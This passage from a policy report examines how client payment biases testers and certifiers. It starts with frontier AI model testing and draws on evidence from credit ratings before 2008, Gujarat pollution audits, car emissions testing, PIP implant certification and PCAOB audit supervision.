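| One tester who waives half of all failures | 60 | 877.5 | 6.4% |
| Best result from five strict testers | 67 | 900 | 7.0% |

With these inputs, shopping among five strict and honest testers does slightly more damage than hiring one who waives half of all failures. Either problem would be hard to detect from a single certificate, because a pass would be worded the same way.

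The example also shows why a waiver can seem reasonable to the people involved. The strict tester fails 125 models, 45 of which are safe, so a developer who insists that the result is a false alarm will be right 36% of the time. A tester who waives failures only after finding good evidence of a mistake will improve the test, but waiving them because the client objects will damage it.

### When reputation keeps a paid tester honest

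Some testers stand up to the clients who pay them. Arthur Andersen, the founder of the accounting firm, once refused to give way to a client "for all the money in the city of Chicago", as Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recount. The firm built its business on that reputation. Much later, influence within the firm shifted from its internal ethics watchdogs to its salespeople, and senior management overruled the watchdogs' advice on Enron.

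*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains the theory behind such refusals. A tester with many clients has little to gain from one client's misconduct, and could lose the reputation that all its other business depends on. This incentive is especially effective if the law requires a certificate, because the tester can then stop a client's wrongdoing by refusing to issue one. Repeated business can help too, since a careful developer has reason to keep paying for a certificate that people believe. Cole and Cooley reach a similar conclusion about credit ratings. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay for them.

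For this to work, outsiders must be able to recognise a bad certificate and trace it to the tester, preferably soon. The tester's reputation must be worth more to it than any single client, and it must expect to stay in business long enough to care about that reputation. Langenbucher notes that these conditions can fail, especially during market euphoria or when a client also buys consulting services. In the inequality, a large client or a consulting contract raises G, and failures that are hard to see lower p.

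Frontier AI testing currently meets these conditions poorly. Testers have few possible clients, and a serious failure may never happen or may be impossible to trace to a particular test. Large audit firms are a partial exception because they have so much other business, but individual partners may still depend on one client. A legal requirement for certificates could also weaken testers' incentive to protect their reputations, because developers would have to keep buying certificates even if nobody trusted them.

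Liability could make up some of the difference by adding damages to the income a tester would lose. In the example with four clients and a 12% chance of exposure, the firm would have to expect damages of at least $26 million for honesty to be more profitable. But courts usually act late and only in egregious cases, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed reviewers from most claims. Langenbucher opposes simply transferring proposals for strict liability from finance to AI. Courts would also have no settled standards for judging an AI test.

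The threat of a lawsuit does little to correct a bias that testers don't notice in themselves. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told American financial regulators that better training and stronger sanctions would not solve the problem, and that only removing the conflict of interest would. An eight-point gap in one experiment can't justify a claim that strong, but penalties do work best on people who know they are doing something wrong. Penalties on testers would also not stop a developer from shopping among honest testers until one passes its model, because that tester has done nothing wrong.

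## What went wrong with credit ratings before 2008?

The best evidence on how much client payment matters comes from credit ratings. Banks chose and paid the agencies that graded their mortgage investments, and in 2007 and 2008 those agencies withdrew thousands of top grades. Economists have since compared ratings paid for by different parties, and two of them obtained one agency's calculations. This research suggests that payment inflated ratings, but that mistakes about the housing market probably did more damage.

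### Who pays for a rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for default. Ratings of BBB or better are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative, or "junk". Moody's, the other large agency, uses slightly different symbols for much the same scale.

John Moody published the first ratings, of railway bonds, in 1909 and earned his money by selling them to investors, who were free to ignore them. Regulators later wrote ratings into their rules. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade securities, and that the amount of capital insurers need depends on the ratings of what they own. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of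 Ratings* that under such rules a rating could move the market even if it contained no information about risk, because it affects who may buy the bond.

Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. Issuers were willing to pay because an unrated bond was hard to sell. The change made ratings free to everyone else.

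### How a rating made risky loans easy to sell

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of home loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments, an arrangement called a mortgage-backed security. The bank divides the security into slices, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The bottom tranche of $5 million takes the first losses, the middle tranche of $15 million takes the next, and the senior tranche of $80 million loses money only after the other two are worthless. If the loans lose 10% of their value, the senior investors still get all their money back. An agency can therefore reasonably rate the senior tranche AAA even if many of the borrowers are poor risks.

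Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks put many of them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys loans, bonds or other debts and pays for them by selling tranches of its own. Suppose a CDO buys the middle tranches of 100 mortgage pools like this one, and its senior tranche makes up 75% of the CDO. If the pools do badly at different times, the senior tranche looks very safe, since a quarter of the middle tranches could become worthless before its investors lost anything. But if house prices fall across the whole country, the pools all lose money together.

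| Loss in every mortgage pool | Pools' senior tranches lose | Pools' middle tranches lose | CDO's senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 33% | 11% |
| 15% | 0% | 67% | 56% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of senior tranche could be rated AAA, even though a national fall in house prices could wipe out one and leave the other untouched.

AAA ratings made CDOs worth creating. Investors accept low interest on AAA investments, so a CDO could borrow cheaply, buy riskier debts that paid more, and leave the difference for the people who ran it and the investors who were last in line for repayment. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the debts inside the CDOs they studied had an average rating of BB+, just below investment grade. Yet 84% of the rated securities those CDOs issued, measured by value,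 were AAA, compared with 12% for corporate bonds over the same years.

CDO prospectuses typically made particular ratings a condition of the sale, and banks could design a deal to get them. The agencies gave away their rating software, so a bank usually knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. The bank and the agency might then negotiate over the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency.

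The client was also much more powerful than an ordinary company that sells a bond every few years. Few banks had both the steady supply of loans and the network of large investors needed to arrange these deals regularly. In 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, examined a sample of subprime mortgage deals and found that 12 arrangers accounted for about 80% of them. An agency that upset one of these arrangers could lose a stream of large fees. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three main agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these deals.

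### The downgrades

American house prices stopped rising in 2006, and more borrowers began to default. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities within a few days. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its final report of 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

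The commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crisis, called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". The causes it gave for the failures at Moody's included pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and a relentless drive for market share, but also flawed computer models, too few resources despite record profits, and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

Senate investigators spent two years on the crisis and published many internal documents, which Insurance Journal (2011) reports showed Moody's and S&P failing to heed their own warnings about the mortgage market. In a 2004 message, an S&P employee arranged a meeting about changing the criteria for some CDOs because the agency risked losing deals. The SEC's examination found that an analyst had worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and had written that the deal "could be structured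 by cows and we would rate it". Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, did not think the agency's ratings of mortgage-backed CDOs were wrong in 2005, but thought it was not "allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right".

These messages show what a few people thought, not how often anyone changed a rating to please a client. The SEC reviewed more than two million emails. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards for issuers, and Griffin and Tang accept that the emails contained little beyond a few embarrassing examples.

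A downgrade also does not mean that investors lost their money. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, an NBER summary of work by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, covers mortgage securities issued without government backing. By the end of 2013, total losses on these securities were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. Losses on those rated AAA averaged only 2.3%. The worst failure was in the ratings of CDOs built from such securities, which had write-downs of about $420 billion on $641 billion issued. The table above shows roughly the same pattern, so the 83% figure, although correct, exaggerates how badly AAA mortgage securities performed.

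### What happened when S&P changed payers

Researchers can isolate the effect of payment by comparing ratings of the same kind of bond under two payment arrangements. S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 comes close to allowing this. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its rating of each bond served as a benchmark. Changes in the economy or in the quality of new bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, but only S&P changed its source of income.

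While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered an issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or because their lower credit quality gave the issuer more to gain. S&P may have been too strict before, but if it was only correcting that, it had no obvious reason to limit the increases to these bonds.

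This is probably the cleanest evidence that issuer payment raises ratings, but the effect is small. It is a fifth of a category, too little to turn a junk bond into an AAA one. The study covers ordinary corporate bonds, which came from many separate companies and which analysts had decades of experience judging. The effect could well have been larger for CDOs, where agencies had fewer clients and more room for judgement, but the 1974 switch can't be used to test this because CDOs did not yet exist.

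Payment by issuers may affect when ratings change as well as how high they are. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Jess Cornaggia and Kimberly Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a growing risk of default. Some investors prefer stable ratings. For example, a fund that must sell any bond that falls below investment grade doesn't want ratings to change every month. Part of the delay may therefore have come from investors' preference for stability.

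### Larger AAA tranches than the model allowed

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main rating agencies. The data included the inputs to the agency's model, the model's results and the ratings the agency gave.

The model simulates many possible futures for a CDO's assets and finds a loss so large that the assets have only a tiny chance of exceeding it. At Fitch, for example, the permitted chance for an AAA rating was 0.08% over seven years. If L is that loss, as a share of the assets, the lower tranches must be able to absorb L, and the largest AAA tranche the model allows is

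AAA share = 1 − L.

With L at 30%, up to 70% of the deal can be AAA. Griffin and Tang use the term "adjustment" for the gap between this figure and the AAA share that the agency approved.

The adjustment was upward in 84% of cases. The average AAA tranche was about 63% of the deal under the model, and the adjustment added another 12.1% of the deal. The adjustment was largest for CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the bottom fifth, the average share was 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points to bring it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the average was already 85.3% and the adjustment was essentially zero. As a result, CDOs with very different assets ended up with AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

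The agencies had always said that a committee, not a computer, decided ratings. An experienced manager, insurance or an emergency line of credit could justify a larger AAA tranche. Griffin and Tang tested these explanations and found they did not account for the adjustments. The larger a CDO's adjustment was, the more severe its later downgrades tended to be. If the committees had added useful information the model lacked, the opposite would have been more likely.

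The agency also didn't keep to its own standard. According to Griffin and Tang (2012), 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the default standard the agency had set for AA. Around the start of that month, the agency began applying the AAA standard to new deals, but it kept using the looser one in follow-up reports on older deals. The looser standard added about 2.7% of a deal to the AAA tranches, much less than the adjustments did. The two together left the average AAA tranche with only as much protection as the agency's rules required for BBB. In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang estimated that correct ratings would have reduced the value of the AAA tranches in their sample by about $86 billion.

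Their data came from an agency that issuers paid throughout, so they could not compare it with one that investors paid. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined motive more directly in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* by comparing two departments of the same agency. One rated new deals, which brought in business, while the other monitored CDOs after their sale and had different financial incentives. The department that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions, and changes in the assets and the time between the two reports did not explain the difference. By the monitoring department's methods, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test. A general failure to foresee the housing crash can't easily explain why one department was more optimistic than another in the same company.

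Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that an agency was more likely to adjust a CDO's rating upwards when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. A bank didn't have to dismiss the stricter agency if that agency had already raised its rating, so looking only for banks that switched agencies would miss much of the pressure on agencies.

### A third competitor

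Before the crisis, many politicians and investors thought that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed across those industries.

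As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, according to one statistical model. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

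Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. The companies had therefore not become harder to judge, so it is unlikely that Fitch had simply grown fastest where default was hard to predict anyway. They also got similar results using only the growth they could have forecast from Fitch's position in 1995. Shopping among agencies is an unlikely explanation too, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave it less reason to protect one.

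Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined their result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence on corporate bonds therefore doesn't settle whether competition inflates ratings, but it gives little reason to hope that a new entrant will make client-paid agencies stricter.

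### Bad models, little data and buyers with no choice

Several other explanations don't depend on who paid for the ratings. The first is that the agencies, like most people in the market, badly misjudged house prices. The Senate report found that Moody's and S&P used models with too little data on how high-risk mortgages would perform. Many of these loans were of a new kind, and most of the available data came from years when house prices were rising. In those years, a borrower in difficulty could sell the house or take out a new loan, so even bad loans rarely caused large losses.

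CDOs were especially sensitive to mistakes about how many loans would fail together. *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* finds that omitting a hidden risk that affects many borrowers at once makes the AAA tranche 5.4% too large. That is less than half the average adjustment that Griffin and Tang found, but the agencies could have made other modelling mistakes at the same time.

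The banks' own losses support the view that the ratings were an honest mistake. Merrill Lynch kept large amounts of "super-safe" mortgage securities and lost billions of dollars on them, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that losses were concentrated in a group of large financial institutions. If the banks had known that the AAA ratings were worthless, they would presumably have sold more of these securities.

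A rough calculation suggests that an agency that followed its own model exactly would still have given AAA ratings to many CDOs that later failed. Without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche in Griffin and Tang's sample would have been about 60% of a deal. Write-downs on mortgage-backed CDOs came to about two-thirds of the amount issued. A loss of that size would wipe out the 40% of the deal beneath the AAA tranche and then take more than 40% of the AAA investors' money. This calculation combines averages from different groups of CDOs, so the result is only approximate.

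Payment may still have done harm by helping to keep the bad models in use. An agency that spent money on a stricter model would have lost deals to its rivals, and nobody would have known for years whether the stricter model was right. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's and S&P made their models more conservative in 2006 but did not re-examine the securities they had already rated. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this was neglect and how much was reluctance to upset clients.

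Banks also took advantage of the ratings. If two securities have the same rating but one pays more interest, the market probably considers it riskier. A CDO that buys the higher-paying one earns more without needing a larger safety margin under the agency's rules. Mortgage securities that went into CDOs were later downgraded at least twice as severely as comparable securities that had the same initial rating but stayed out of CDOs. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a 2009 Harvard thesis on 735 mortgage-backed CDOs, attributes their losses mainly to low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007. It also finds that results depended on which bank arranged the deal, and criticises the agencies for relying on models with imprecise inputs.

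The last explanation is that many buyers needed a rating to satisfy a rule, whether or not it was accurate. A fund manager who may buy only highly rated securities but wants the highest possible return benefits from an inflated rating until the investment fails. Changing who pays for ratings wouldn't remove this motive. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. This helped investors earn the extra income while avoiding the capital requirements on lower-rated bonds.

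### The case for letting issuers pay

The most detailed argument for the existing system is in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), by Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The online version names no funder, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone with an interest in the outcome paid for the work.

Mandel argues that when issuers pay, everyone can see the ratings, and investors, journalists and academics can check them. The agencies publish their methods, and they know that investigators will go through their decisions after the crisis that ends every credit boom. Most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency, so issuers gain less by shopping for a favorable one. When a security has only one rating, investors tend to trust it less and demand more interest.

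He also compares the 2006 ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs with their performance ten years later. Even in these markets, securities with higher ratings had defaulted less often. The ratings therefore contained some information, but this is a weak test of whether they were inflated, because raising every rating by the same amount would have left the order unchanged. An insurer whose capital requirement depends on the grade itself needs more than the right order. Becker and Milbourn similarly argue that regulation needs each grade to have a stable meaning.

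The protection Mandel expects from investors and second opinions also failed where it mattered most. One study he quotes found that mortgage securities with one rating had much higher losses than those with several, but only below AAA, and most of these securities were AAA. But Griffin and colleagues found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. Interest rates on new CDOs also did not reflect the more favourable assumptions that Griffin and Tang found in 2011, so investors were apparently not correcting for them.

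Mandel is more convincing on the weaknesses of the alternatives. If investors pay for ratings, they will want cautious ones when they buy a bond, because these lower the price, and slow downgrades once they own it. If an official body assigns agencies to issuers at random for a fixed fee, an agency gets the same work whether its analysis is excellent or mediocre. The official body could drop agencies that perform badly, but it would need a whole credit cycle to identify them. It might also pressure agencies not to downgrade the government's own debt.

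### Section 939F

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the crisis. According to Langenbucher, it gave the SEC more power to supervise rating agencies and required the agencies to improve their internal controls, follow stricter rules on conflicts of interest and publish statistics on their ratings' performance. It also lowered a legal barrier for investors suing over a rating, though this had little effect in practice. A separate provision required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, which addressed the problem of buyers who had to rely on them.

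Congress came close to changing who chose the rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to create a board, with a majority of investors, that would assign an agency to give each structured product, such as a mortgage security or CDO, its first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others.

The final Act contained a weaker version, section 939F, which required the SEC to study the conflict of interest and possible ways of assigning agencies. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system, with Franken's as the default, but only as it judged necessary or appropriate in the public interest. Its staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. That discussion took place the following May, but the SEC did not set up an assignment system.

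The question came up again in late 2019, when an SEC advisory committee on the bond market began to discuss other ways of paying agencies. By then the Government Accountability Office had identified seven alternatives, several of them untried. Langenbucher's overview of the post-crisis reforms, written in May 2026, still includes no American system for assigning agencies. The European Union went a little further than the United States, requiring issuers to change agencies periodically in certain cases and making agencies liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

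Tighter supervision may have helped even though issuers still paid the agencies. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016 and finds that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate them for market share. But governments are unusual clients, so the result may not apply to banks that bring an agency dozens of deals.

The practice of having issuers pay for ratings has survived partly because each alternative has its own conflict of interest, and partly because the people directly involved had little reason to replace it. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, who told his board in 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". He explained that issuers want high ratings, investors don't want downgrades,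 and bankers try to game the agencies for a slightly better price. Pension savers and taxpayers would have gained from more accurate ratings, but they neither paid for them nor chose the agencies.

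## What happened in other industries where companies paid their inspectors?

Research on credit ratings relies on historical changes that the researchers did not control, but pollution inspectors have been studied in a randomised trial, which provides better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the environmental regulator changed the way about half of a group of factories got their auditors, then measured what the auditors reported and what the factories emitted.

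### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed an inaccurate report.

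These safeguards achieved very little, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) show in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants that hired their own auditors paid them about 24,000 rupees on average ($480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

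The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A control group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
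- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants to check how accurate the old system was. The auditors' and colleges' readings differed most clearly for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants were within the legal limit, including 73% that were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges' repeat checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit, but also more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted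 to please clients would have had no reason to hide good results, so some auditors were probably writing down a standard pass without measuring anything.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the control group were false passes, compared with about 5% under the new arrangements, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

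The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group, mostly because water pollution was 0.3 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

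The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and kept polluting as before.

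### What the trial can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from ending payment by the plant and how much from the surprise checks or the higher fee.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy had effects of their own. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors in the control group reported more accurately when one of their plants had recently had a surprise check.

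Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the fee doesn't cover laboratory tests, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip them. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and make them up. If plants can still choose their auditors, even an auditor who faces checks benefits from a reputation for leniency. This reasoning is persuasive, but it means a government that copies only one of the changes can't cite the trial as evidence that that change alone will work.

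The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have started to collude with the colleges that checked them. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit each year, although the penalties included closure. More honest auditing gives the dirtiest plants more reason to avoid being audited.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012, with random allocation, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it took effect in January 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt only some of these measures. They bar auditors with ties to a project and assign the work at random, as Down To Earth reports in *India notifies Environment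 Audit Rules, 2025*. But they leave fees to future government guidelines and don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

### Car owners who choose their own tester

The evidence suggests that garages that test car exhausts are easier to corrupt than the earlier argument about reputation implies. By that argument, a garage should be hard to corrupt because it has thousands of customers and would lose little if one left, whereas a tester in Gujarat could lose a valuable client by reporting honestly.

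Some American states run their own emissions testing stations, but most license private garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests by more than 11,000 facilities in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages were also more lenient. Differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the correlation between competition and leniency, but it fits the garages' incentives. Competition leads to leniency especially when garages can't compete freely on price, because an easy pass is one of the few other things they can offer.

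Reputation doesn't keep garages strict, because most drivers want a pass and few will ever notice the extra pollution. In the earlier calculation, a lenient tester lost its other clients if it was exposed, but a garage known for easy passes gains customers. The people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage. Only the state has a reason to punish leniency, and it has to detect it first.

Bennett and colleagues cite models, including one by Bolton and colleagues, in which one rating agency can serve a market better than two. A monopoly has drawbacks, such as high prices and slow service, but a government that licenses more testers to relieve a shortage should expect some of them to compete by being lenient unless it checks their work.

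### Breast implants and a narrow inspection

In the European Union, manufacturers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess whether products meet EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

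PIP was filling breast implants with industrial-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants conformed to safety rules. *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

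If that is right, TÜV Rheinland could have done everything its contract required and still missed the fraud. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in a few implants bought from a hospital, but the certifier didn't consider that part of its job. Patients had no way of knowing this, and presumably took a safety certificate to mean that somebody had examined the implant itself.

The courts disagreed about whether the certifier was to blame:

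| Year | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | German regional court | Not liable; it had not breached its duty of care |
| 2013 | French commercial court | Liable, and must pay victims and distributors millions of euros |
| 2015 | French appeal court | Not liable; hundreds of women must repay their damages |
| 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Clarified notified bodies' duties, but left liability to national courts |
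| 2021 | Paris appeal court | Not liable to many of the claimants, including all those who got their implants before September 2006 |

The French court that found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 thought a suitably thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The EU court took a narrower view, holding that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the judgment had increased the uncertainty, since each country's courts would still apply different liability rules. The account of the 2021 decision comes from TÜV Rheinland itself, in its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

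By then, eleven years had passed since the implants came off the market. A certifier has little financial reason to look harder if doing so risks this year's renewal fee, while a judgment against it may take a decade or may not come at all. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, writes that the case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device laws. The revised rules require unannounced visits to manufacturers, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

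### A supervisor for company auditors

The United States also continued to let companies pay their auditors after its largest auditing scandal, but it put the auditors under a public supervisor. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after Arthur Andersen, its auditor and consultant, had approved misleading accounts for years. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

A committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, now has to hire and oversee the auditor. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress only ordered a study of that idea.

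The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, publishes a report on each inspection, and can punish firms. Its inspectors review the firm's files on a sample of its audits and record a serious "Part I.A" deficiency if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

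That doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published. Inspectors also select most audits for their apparent risk. At Deloitte in 2025, they chose 48 of 64 audits that way and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. The rates below therefore overstate how common poor audits are, and the PCAOB warns against comparing them too closely from year to year.

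| Inspection year | Big Four firms | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | – |

The figures up to 2022 come from *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (Thomson Reuters, 2025), and the later ones come from the PCAOB and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had deficiencies in about a third of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025.

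Two decades after the reform, inspectors were still finding that the world's best-known audit firms had signed a fifth to a quarter of the audits selected for inspection without enough evidence. That reflects badly on the auditors, but the supervisor succeeded in exposing failures that nobody outside the firms would otherwise have known about.

Investors seem to value the supervision. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that came under the new regime at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end. Once a company's auditor came under public oversight, investors reacted more strongly to the company's earnings news, which suggests that they found the figures more believable. However, the study measures investors' trust, which can rise without the accounts becoming more accurate.

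The sudden drop to 8% in 2025 is harder to interpret. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' combined improvement at 1 in 14,000. That calculation doesn't show whether audits got better or inspections got easier. A change in how inspectors chose audits doesn't obviously explain the results at Deloitte, at least, where they made the same number of risk-based and random selections in 2024 and 2025.

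The post's author suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it privately before the board. In 2025 the board gave all four firms' reports the same date, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms contested their findings. The author admits that this involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

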